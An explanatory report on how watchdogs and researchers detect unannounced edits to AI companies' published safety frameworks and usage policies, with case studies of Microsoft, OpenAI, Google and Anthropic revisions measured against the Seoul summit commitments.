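# Tracking silent changes to AI companies' published safety policies

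## The summit pledges and the documents that carry them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of voluntary safety promises, most of them around international summits. These include promises to test models for dangerous abilities and to hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. The companies keep the details in documents on their own websites, where they can change the wording at any time, and they do not always explain the changes. A few nonprofit groups and academic researchers therefore save dated copies of the documents, compare each copy with the one before it, and check the differences against what the company announced.

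### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In September, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Companies at the summit agreed to support independent evaluation and testing of their next models, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

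At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), the pledge that matters most here. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework, a standing document on how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks from its models.

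The frameworks were due at the third summit, in Paris, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which had twelve entries in December 2025. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. Of the remaining six signatories, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

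By the Paris summit, governments were already losing interest in AI safety. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count the references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations in *For People, Planet, and Progress*: fifteen at Bletchley, fourteen at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi, where the fourth summit met in February 2026. In New Delhi, thirteen developers signed new pledges, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, agreeing to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people constantly discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors but that these risks never reached the official outcome.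 The Seoul pledge is therefore still the summit pledge to compare a company's documents against on catastrophic risk.

### What the companies agreed at Seoul

The text has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces it in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) from a copy it took that September. The text covers only "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

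The preamble contains the duty to publish a framework. Paragraph I covers risk assessment across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they had adequately reduced it. They are to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, explain how they chose the threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold may refer to a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, or its safeguards, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

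Under paragraphs III and IV, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds and the process they will follow if a model meets or exceeds one. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

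In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to assign staff and resources to the work (VI). They also promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit (VII). Finally, they promise to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in judging the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII).

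The preamble allows that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is unsettled. It also commits the companies to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates" when their approaches change.

The signatories promised little about what the notice would contain. The text sets no deadline or format, and it does not require companies to list the individual changes or keep the old version online beside the new one. A blog post explaining in general terms why a company has rewritten its framework would arguably be enough, even if it didn't show which promises had changed. The permission for companies to change their approaches is also broad. It applies to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and paragraph IV contains the promise not to build or release an unsafe model. On a literal reading, only the three general outcomes above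 those paragraphs are fixed, the first being that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". It is unclear whether the signatories meant to allow that much change.

The British government logs edits to its web page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The update history has two entries, one for the page's first publication on 21 May 2024 and one for the addition of more organisations on 7 February 2025. The second entry doesn't name the added organisations, so readers have to compare the old and new lists to identify them.

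### Frameworks, usage policies and commitment pages

A company's safety promises are usually spread over several documents, some easier to track over time than others. The most formal are safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These tend to have a title, a date and a version number, so when a new version appears, readers at least know that something has changed.

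Usage policies are rules for customers. They prohibit uses such as planning violence or exploiting children. By publishing them, a company also promises to police what people do with its models. Companies revise these rules as new kinds of abuse appear.

The loosest kind of document is an ordinary web page where a company lists its commitments and describes how it is meeting them. Anthropic has one in its Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026. It groups the company's practices by subject and lists the related pledges under each, including those from Seoul and New Delhi. The page also describes the company's framework as "designed to evolve" and its usage policy as regularly updated, so one company maintains all three kinds of document and revises each on its own schedule. Anthropic keeps half-yearly archives of the hub, which help but could miss a sentence added in March and removed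 in May.

In all three cases the company controls both the promise and the record of it. Each party to a contract holds a copy that the other can't alter, but a web page shows only the current text, so earlier versions may be unavailable unless someone saved them. The company decides whether to give an edit a new version number, whether to describe the change, and whether to leave the old text up.

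In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and could not retrieve three that were known to exist. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text under the same address or version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name. Anthropic had published a list of changes to a companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers had no way to check the list.

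### Which changes count, and which are silent

Most edits to a long document are trivial, so tracking them requires a rule for picking out the ones that matter. This report's rule follows Zhu's. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A change to it is material if it affects what the commitment covers, when it applies, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a given result. Zhu ranks how binding a commitment is by its wording. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice ("we test") are the strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Moving a commitment from one level to another is material, but fixing a typo, renumbering a section or rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

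If a company promises to test for several risks "including" cyberattacks, later removing cyberattacks from the list is a material change, because the company had committed to testing for them. The removal would not be material if the promise had said "such as cyberattacks", which only gives an example.

The other half of the comparison is the company's account, meaning whatever the company itself published about the revision. This might be a changelog, a table of versions, an announcement, or a redline (a copy of the document with every textual change marked). News coverage and remarks employees make in a personal capacity do not count.

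A material change is announced if someone who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the class of commitments it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account does not identify the change at all. For example, a hypothetical company promises, "We will have an outside laboratory test every new model for biological-weapons risk before release, and we will publish the results." It then edits the promise in one of three ways, each with its own changelog entry.

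| Edit to the sentence | What the edit affects | Changelog entry | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will have" becomes "We may have" | How binding the promise is | "Outside testing before release is now at our discretion" | Announced |
| "Every new model" becomes "our largest new model" | What the promise covers | "Revised our commitments on outside testing" | Partly announced |
| "And we will publish the results" disappears | What the company discloses | "Minor edits for clarity" | Silent |

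All three edits loosen the promise, and they differ in state only because of the entries beside them. If the company had written "we will no longer publish outside test results" for the last one, that deletion would be announced. "We have loosened our outside-testing commitments" would be enough for any of the three, even without quoting the sentence, because it identifies the class of commitment and the direction of the change. Changing "before release" to "prior to release" would need no entry, because it is not material.

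Zhu separately records revisions that had no account of the changes. In revisions that had one, 30 percent of material changes were silent in the sense used here, and another 34 percent were only partly announced.

The word "silent" describes a mismatch between two public texts. It can sound like an accusation, but Zhu uses it with "no implication of motive". Anyone can read the new wording, so a silent change is not secret. A company might leave a change out of its changelog because the author was summarising by theme and the clause fit none, because nobody thought it important, or because somebody hoped it would go unnoticed. The published record looks the same in each case, so choosing between these explanations takes other evidence, such as internal messages or testimony.

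### The case for revising

The people involved in the early frameworks expected them to change. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to what good policies might contain, came out just before the Bletchley summit. It advised that thresholds "may be refined periodically" because future capabilities were so uncertain. Tests for dangerous abilities were new and unreliable, and safeguards agreed in advance might prove insufficient. The UK government press release from the Seoul summit quotes OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcoming the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science" and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praising the flexibility to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also treats updates as a normal part of such policies.

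The Seoul text arguably requires companies to update their frameworks, rather than just allowing it. Companies committed to keep reviewing their internal governance and to keep improving how they define thresholds and judge safeguards. At the time of the Paris summit, OpenAI cited the duty of continuous review as a reason for the update it was preparing to its Preparedness Framework. A framework that still had its 2023 wording three years later would be poor evidence of continuous review. Some changes that loosen a rule will also be right, for instance when a test has turned out to measure nothing useful.

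The same British paper that recommended refining thresholds also recommended specifying them in advance, so that companies could respond at once and outsiders could hold them to account. The two recommendations are in tension, because a threshold serves those purposes only if it stays the same as a model approaches it. Revising a threshold years ahead, on better evidence, looks very different from revising it in the month a new model is about to cross it. This is one reason trackers need the date of an edit as well as its content.

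A change in a policy's text also does not necessarily mean a change in practice. A company may delete a promise to use outside testers but keep using them, or move the promise to another document. It may also stop doing what a policy describes while leaving the text unchanged for years. Comparing versions provides evidence only about what the company has publicly committed to do.

Once a company removes a promise from its policy, it can later abandon the practice without breaking its word. Zhu also points out that auditors who read only the latest version will measure the company against the loosened wording, without knowing that it once promised more. There are strong reasons to let companies revise their frameworks, but those reasons don't justify leaving the changes unlisted. At Seoul, the companies accepted a duty to explain along with the freedom to revise.

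## How watchdogs save pages, compare versions and find changes

To check whether a company has explained its edits, an outsider needs the old text, the new text and whatever the company published about the revision. Watchdogs therefore have to save copies before they know which ones will matter. A program can quickly list every difference between two copies, but it takes longer to decide which differences change a promise and whether the company disclosed them.

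### Saving a dated copy

Open Terms Archive, a free and open-source system for tracking online services' published terms, documents in detail how it saves pages. Someone first writes a declaration, a short file that names the service, the type of document, its web address and the part of the page that contains the text. According to Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, the software then fetches that address several times a day and stores each result as a snapshot, a dated copy of the page.

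Choosing which addresses to track is difficult because a tracker can only catch edits to pages on its list, and new versions can appear elsewhere. Microsoft put its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) at one address and the revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) at another, so a program that kept fetching the first file would have missed the second. It is safer to watch both a framework and the page that links to it.

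To find past versions, Zhu first checked the companies' own framework pages and version histories, then their announcement posts, and then the Internet Archive's lists of captures. Zhu used other trackers for leads but never as the only evidence that a version existed, and never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering.

A saved web page includes menus, footers and cookie notices as well as the policy. Open Terms Archive's software selects the terms, removes leftovers such as advertisements, and filters out anything that changes often without affecting the meaning. Open Terms Archive's *Declaring terms* gives examples from real sites. Reddit's user agreement had a drop-down menu listing the company's other policies. Twitter's terms page had a hidden line of text that appeared when the software converted the page to plain text. A link on a Facebook page included a code that kept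 changing, although the link led to the same place. Open Terms Archive also recommends converting phrases like "Updated X days ago" into a fixed date, because otherwise the page would seem to change every day.

If the cleaned text differs from the last saved version, the software records a new one. It also keeps the raw snapshot, because a badly written filter can delete part of the policy along with the menus. Whoever runs the tracker can then correct the filter and extract the text from the snapshot again, even years later.

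Many trackers also store a hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so anyone can download the company's current file, compute its hash and check it against the saved one. This makes it easy to catch a file that a company has replaced without changing the version number. In February 2025, for example, the hash of Google DeepMind's framework changed when the company corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, although the version number was still 2.0.

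A hash can show that a saved copy has not changed since the tracker published the hash, but not that the copy came from the company. Readers have to trust the tracker for that, or find a matching copy that somebody else saved independently.

### Comparing the copies

The next step is a diff, a machine comparison of two texts. The program lines up the texts, finds the passages they share, and marks everything else as deleted or added. It compares wording rather than meaning, so a moved paragraph may appear as a deletion and an addition.

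A raw diff can bury an important edit among trivial ones. In its 2026 revision, Microsoft changed "tracked capability" to "tracked high-risk capability" in many places and put a new date at the foot of every page. The diff marks each of these edits, though most don't change what Microsoft promised. A new deadline might take up a single line among them.

A reviewer therefore has to work through the differences by hand, or with a language model's help, and apply the test of materiality. Zhu takes each commitment in the old version and looks anywhere in the new one for a passage that covers the same subject. If there isn't one, Zhu checks whether the commitment has moved to another document. Finally, Zhu looks through the new version for commitments that weren't in the old one. This takes longer than reading a diff, but it is better at distinguishing promises a company has dropped from those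 it has moved and reworded.

The reviewer then compares the material changes with the company's account. Doing this last helps, because a reviewer who reads the changelog first may look mainly for the changes it lists.

Before publishing, a tracker can also ask the company what happened, though the answer may be about the company's practice rather than the wording. In March 2025, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website commitments made under the Biden administration. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

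Companies' replies need checking too. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a published summary of a model's abilities and testing. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated mode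 had been running on the new model all along. The Midas Project could draw that inference only because it had Google's first answer on record.

Finally, the tracker publishes its finding. The most useful entries include both texts, the capture dates and the company's account, so readers can repeat the comparison. Open Terms Archive's contributors also write short memos explaining what a significant change means for users.

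### Microsoft's review interval

One sentence in Microsoft's framework is enough to show how the comparison works. Under the heading "Updates to this framework", Microsoft promised in February 2025 to discuss regularly how the document might need to improve. Comparing that sentence with the version of February 2026 gives the following diff, shortened here:

```
- Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion ...
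+ At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion ...
```

The edit changes only the timing of the commitment. Microsoft is still the one who acts, "will" is still as binding, and the subject of the discussion is the same. This is still a material change because it loosens the commitment. "At least" allows Microsoft to hold the discussion more often without requiring it to. If the company let eleven months pass between discussions, it would have broken the 2025 promise but kept the 2026 one.

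Microsoft's changelog for the revision has six items, and the relevant one reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The change is partly announced, because readers can tell that the timetable has changed and why, but not whether reviews will become more or less frequent.

The changelog mentions the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. A reader who knew this could guess the new interval, but would still need to know that the old one was six months. The test is what someone would learn from the changelog alone. The case is close enough that Zhu's study at first classed the change as announced, and reclassed it only after three repeat codings all disagreed.

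The same changelog item could also refer to an edit that mostly goes in the opposite direction. In 2025, Microsoft said it would publish updates when it adopted them, "where appropriate". In 2026, it promised to publish all material revisions within 30 days of adoption. "Adjusting" could describe either this firm deadline or the part of the timetable that became looser.

How often Microsoft's staff discuss the framework is fairly minor, but the changelog uses similar wording for a change that seems more important to me.

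In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat its in-depth tests of a model's dangerous capabilities at least once every six months. Under the 2026 text, it repeats them only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance after significant fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). The changelog mentions "adjusting the cadence" of these tests, again without indicating whether they became more or less frequent. Microsoft kept a six-monthly schedule for the lighter screening that determines which models need the in-depth tests.

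Microsoft also dropped a promise to revisit its list of tracked capabilities "frequently" and didn't mention this in the changelog. Zhu counts 21 material changes in the whole revision, of which three were announced, five partly announced and thirteen silent. Not all of them weakened the policy. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and listed those additions first in the changelog.

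### Who keeps the copies

The Midas Project's Watchtower is a public dashboard that logs edits to AI companies' safety policies, including edits the companies did not announce. It also logs apparent violations, where a company's conduct seems to conflict with a policy that has not changed, as in the Deep Think case. Gallagher groups recent cases by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules, with examples from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

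Watchtower is useful for finding individual edits but not for measuring how common they are. Zhu notes that Watchtower does not define a measure of unannounced change, report how reliable its judgements are, or test whether companies disclose some kinds of change more readily than others. A company with ten entries has not necessarily made more silent changes than one with five, since it may publish more or attract more attention. The Midas Project also argues for tougher rules, which is another reason to read both versions of a policy before relying on an entry about it.

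Open Terms Archive is more systematic, but its generative AI collections have a different focus. Anyone can run the software on their own server and choose what to track. The Sciences Po Law School Clinic in France started one collection on 26 September 2023 to study how AI services responded to draft laws, and volunteers later took it over. It captured 141 documents from 48 services twice a day until it stopped on 1 December 2025. A second collection, on a server in Bremen, began on 11 November 2025 and captures 56 documents from 12 services, also twice a day. Its stated purpose is to help people analyse how AI providers regulate the use of their products, so it suits usage policies better than safety frameworks.

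The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, saves public web pages of every kind, so it often has copies from before any specialist tracker started. It supplied fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection, including the first uploads of Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks. Both companies later replaced those uploads under the same version number, and without the archive's copies, outsiders would have had only the replacements. However, the archive captures pages at irregular intervals and does not sort important edits from trivial ones.

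METR's index of frameworks is a good starting list of documents to watch. It gives the date each company published its framework and, for some, the date of the last update. These dates can alert a reader to a new version but don't show what changed in it. METR also compares the frameworks with one another in its report on their common elements, first published in August 2024 and updated in December 2025. That report shows what the companies' policies share at a given time, whereas a tracker compares one company's policy with its earlier versions.

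### False alarms and missed edits

Most changes to a web page have nothing to do with policy. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), a record from a commercial tracking service, describes the removal of several system cards (reports on how a model performed in testing) from OpenAI's safety page on 5 September 2026. OpenAI had only moved them behind a "Load more" button. In May 2026, ConductAtlas logged a change to OpenAI's usage policies that affected only the language menu. The service rated both changes low severity, but someone still had to check that neither was a substantive edit.

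PDF files cause a different kind of false alarm. In Microsoft's first upload of its 2025 framework, the promise to keep risk at "low or medium" came out as "lor medium", and the heading "Capability threshold" lost its last few letters. Microsoft only repaired the text in a replacement file later that month, but a diff of the two files marks a change in a sentence about acceptable risk. The text extracted from OpenAI's April 2025 framework also repeats one passage, because the PDF contains a duplicate text layer.

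Extraction can also hide real edits. Google DeepMind corrected a link in its framework in March 2025 and added a note about it, but the link's new destination does not appear in the extracted text. This correction was harmless, but if a promise depends on details in a linked document, a company could change the promise by pointing the link elsewhere, and a comparison of the visible words would miss it.

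Gaps between captures can also hide edits or make them hard to date. Even a tracker that checks twice a day can miss an edit that a company reverses within hours, and an irregular archive can miss one that lasts for months. ConductAtlas (2026) compares copies of Microsoft's Responsible AI page from 19 April and 2 September 2026. The edits were routine, but a reader with only those two copies could not tell when Microsoft made them between those dates. If a company changed a safety threshold during such a gap, readers might not know whether it did so before or after a model reached the threshold.

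Some pages are difficult to save. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* warns that tracking stops if a document moves or the service denies the software access. Tracking can also fail after a redesign, when the software still saves the page but no longer finds the policy in it. Automated tools have particular trouble with gated portals, which require visitors to register or request access. Zhu obtained one document from such a portal.

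Sometimes an old version survives only in part. The 2024 version of the framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company, is publicly available only as a summary page in English. Zhu compared that summary with the full 2026 document, so some commitments counted as additions may have been in the 2024 original.

Trackers also start late. ConductAtlas took its first snapshot of OpenAI's usage policies on 11 May 2026, so its records can't show earlier edits. If nobody was tracking a page, people may notice an edit only because a reader remembers a sentence that is no longer there. The reader can then search the Internet Archive for an old copy. If there isn't one, outsiders can compare the current page only with the reader's memory. Readers are more likely to remember well-known promises than obscure ones, so a lack of recorded edits is weak evidence that a company made none.

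### Monitoring what models refuse

Comparing versions of a policy can't show that a company has changed its practice if the text stays the same. For some policies, outsiders can test the models instead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that gives models the same requests biweekly and records which ones they refuse.

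The requests cover 421 topics. Of these, 401 came from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the other 20 were subjects that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each topic, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles, because their neutral style leaves little besides the subject that could trigger a refusal. The system prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model to repeat the text. It also runs the text through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags objectionable content.

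Because the requests stay the same, a lasting shift in refusals suggests that the company changed something. Each system refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of requests overall. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Other shifts came without an announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion.

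The second shift came at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion medication. Dai and colleagues treat such coincidences as leads for researchers and journalists to follow up. That seems right, because a deliberate policy decision, a routine model update or a filter change could all produce the same pattern of refusals.

This method works best for rules about what a model will discuss. It reveals little about most of the Seoul commitments, because a model's answers don't show whether the company tested it properly before release, protected it from theft or would have held it back if the tests had gone badly.

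## Edits to commitment pages, usage policies and principles

AI companies also make promises on ordinary web pages that have no version number, so an edit may leave no visible trace. Three such edits drew wide attention. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its usage policies. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In March 2025, a watchdog reported that Anthropic had removed a set of White House commitments from its transparency page.

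All three promises predate the summits. Google made its pledge in 2018, and the other two were in place by the summer of 2023, so these cases can't show whether anyone kept the Seoul commitments. They do show that what a deletion proves depends on where the company made the promise. Anthropic's page only recorded a promise the company had made to the US government, so deleting the record did not withdraw the promise. OpenAI's ban and Google's pledge existed only in the text the companies deleted, so those deletions ended the public commitments, whatever the companies later did in practice.

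### Anthropic's White House commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley summit. Their promises included testing their systems internally and externally before release, investing in cybersecurity, and developing ways to watermark AI-generated content.

In November 2024, Anthropic began listing its pledges on one page, which its policy chief presented as a way to "walk the walk when you talk the talk". Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the page covered 72 promises from the previous sixteen months, a period that goes back to the White House pledge.

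By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" page without publishing a notice, and had renamed the page "Transparency Hub". The Midas Project reported the deletion in a series of posts on X, and People of Color in Tech covered it on 6 March. The deleted text included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. A separate White House pledge on AI-generated sexual images remained on the page.

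Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied in the same thread that this "isn't a change in substance", that it had caused some confusion, and that the company was "working on a fix". He added that Anthropic continued to follow the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech took the reply to mean that the deletion was unintentional, but Clark's quoted words would fit either an accident during the renaming or a deliberate removal by someone who thought the entry no longer mattered.

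The terms of the pledge support Clark on the main point. The signatories of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording is from the September version, for a second group of companies, and the July version has the same clause. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the revocation was not such a regulation, and the companies had made their promises before the order existed. Anthropic was therefore still bound, to the extent that a voluntary pledge is binding, during the weeks when the pledge was missing from its page.

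Anthropic had fixed this by 28 August 2025, when its page listed eight voluntary commitments, with the White House's fourth. But none of the labels linking Anthropic's practices to its pledges mentioned the 2023 White House one. Some of the practices, including sharing information on risks and studying discrimination, did match what the company had promised in that pledge, but readers had to make the connection themselves.

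Anthropic's own archive doesn't reliably show when the White House pledge was removed and restored. The company has published an earlier copy of the page, which also lists the pledge and is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024". But that copy describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on AI and jobs launched in February 2025, so someone edited the page without changing the date. The copy could date from shortly before the pledge was removed or from after it was restored. Either way, a reader relying on it would not learn that the pledge had been missing.

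Anthropic now keeps half-yearly archives that go back to January 2025. The labels on the July 2026 page include a newer pledge from the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group of technology companies, but still omit the 2023 White House pledge. The labels also omitted the White House pledge in August 2025, when the list at the foot of the page included it, so its absence from the labels isn't evidence of a second deletion.

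The three copies also differ in other promises. In the earliest, Anthropic promises that by default it does not train its models on anything users submit, even in the free version. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed that sentence and instead told customers they could opt out of training in their account settings. This change matters more to users than the White House entry. Anthropic announced the change in August 2025, but as a revision of its consumer terms, so a reviewer who looked for a notice only on the transparency page would wrongly class the edit as silent.

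Another edit loosened the wording on elections. In the earliest copy, Anthropic said its usage policy strictly prohibited "activities related to political campaigns or elections". By August 2025, the description covered only "disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections". The company had announced this change too, in a post that month about its usage policy.

A third edit is much harder to classify. In the earliest copy, Anthropic writes, "We work with independent organizations" to test its models, and names the British and American government institutes and METR as examples. In later copies, this becomes "We have worked with". The edit probably changed very little, although the new tense looks weaker because it describes only past work. The original promise was already weak, since the sentence belongs to a list of techniques that Anthropic says it "may employ".

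By August 2025, Anthropic had also added a description of three channels through which employees can raise safety concerns, including an anonymous one for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earliest copy of the page has nothing equivalent.

### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm, including" weapons development and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the whole page. In the new version, it told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned military uses.

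The edit narrowed the policy, which no longer appeared to rule out the many military tasks that don't directly involve weapons, such as writing software or processing procurement orders.

OpenAI noted the revision in its changelog entry for 10 January, writing that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The entry did not disclose that the military ban had been removed, so the removal was a silent change.

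Reporters noticed the change within two days. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the old and new wording on 12 January. The outlet was already watching that phrase, since it had reported the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easily grasped. Felix declined to say whether the principle covered all military use, but repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

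OpenAI explained more in a later statement, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January. The company said it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a longer version published by Verdict, it said it had been unclear whether such projects "would have been allowed under 'military' in our previous policies". The spokesperson said the update was meant to provide clarity and make these discussions possible.

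OpenAI called the edit a clarification, while experts consulted by The Intercept saw it as a weakening. Both descriptions can be true. If the old policy left it unclear whether the DARPA work was allowed, OpenAI resolved the uncertainty by removing the restriction. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about such risks with OpenAI researchers, pointed out that the old policy clearly disallowed military work, whereas the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. The Independent's *OpenAI* quotes OpenAI telling customers they should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit". Much military work is lawful, so a policy that relies on legal compliance permits a lot of it.

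Felix's argument for the shorter rule is partly convincing, because a general ban on harm can cover cases that a list would miss, and customers are more likely to remember it. But a clear rule should let customers work out whether a given use is allowed, and OpenAI's spokesperson would not say whether military uses were allowed.

The deletion shows that OpenAI stopped publicly forbidding military use in January 2024, but it is less certain that the company's conduct changed. OpenAI had never confirmed that it enforced the old ban, and it may already have been tolerating some military use. The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested American military personnel were already using it to speed up paperwork.

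### OpenAI's 2026 revision of the same policy

OpenAI handled a later revision more openly. It dated the new text 21 October 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 November, which gave customers thirty days to prepare. The page links to the previous version and has a sign-up form for update notices. OpenAI's separate help page *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the changes in four points.

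Even so, the summary leaves out which way some of the rules moved. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) from the previous October has a rule against automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include medicine, housing, employment and law enforcement. ConductAtlas recorded the same words on 26 July 2026. In the current text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the beginning of the rule has changed:

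```
- automation of high-stakes decisions ...
+ automation of high-stakes actions ...
```

OpenAI adds that "actions" include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The new wording suits AI agents, which can file a form or move money on a person's behalf. It also tightens the rule. Under the old wording, a developer whose agent submitted insurance claims could have argued that the insurer still made the decision, but that argument no longer works.

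OpenAI says only that it "clarified" the requirements for high-stakes uses, in both the changelog and the help page. Readers can tell which class of rules changed but not that the rules became stricter, so OpenAI only partly announced the change. Because the vague wording hid a tightening, it gives some reason not to assume that companies are vague only when they have something embarrassing to hide.

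The current policy also partly answers the question that Felix avoided. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The company supports such uses when they meet its conditions, which include preserving human judgement over the use of force and avoiding mass domestic surveillance. It may also exempt particular partners from some of its other restrictions, case by case. The list of prohibited uses still includes developing, procuring or using weapons.

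According to OpenAI's changelog, the revision incorporates existing national security principles into the usage policies. Those principles had their own page, so anyone tracking only the usage policies would have missed the fuller statement of OpenAI's position. The changelog entry for January 2024 still has its original wording, which does not mention the military ban.

### Google's weapons pledge

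Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", the company listed four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

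On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a shorter set that had no list of excluded applications. The nearest equivalent is a commitment to use appropriate human oversight and due diligence so that its work aligns with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This still constrains Google, but much less than the list did, because international law prohibits certain weapons and uses of weapons but leaves companies free to build many others.

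Google published a blog post the same day by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and become a general-purpose technology. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and called on companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Bloomberg and The Washington Post reported the missing pledge that day. When reporters asked about it, Google referred them to the blog post.

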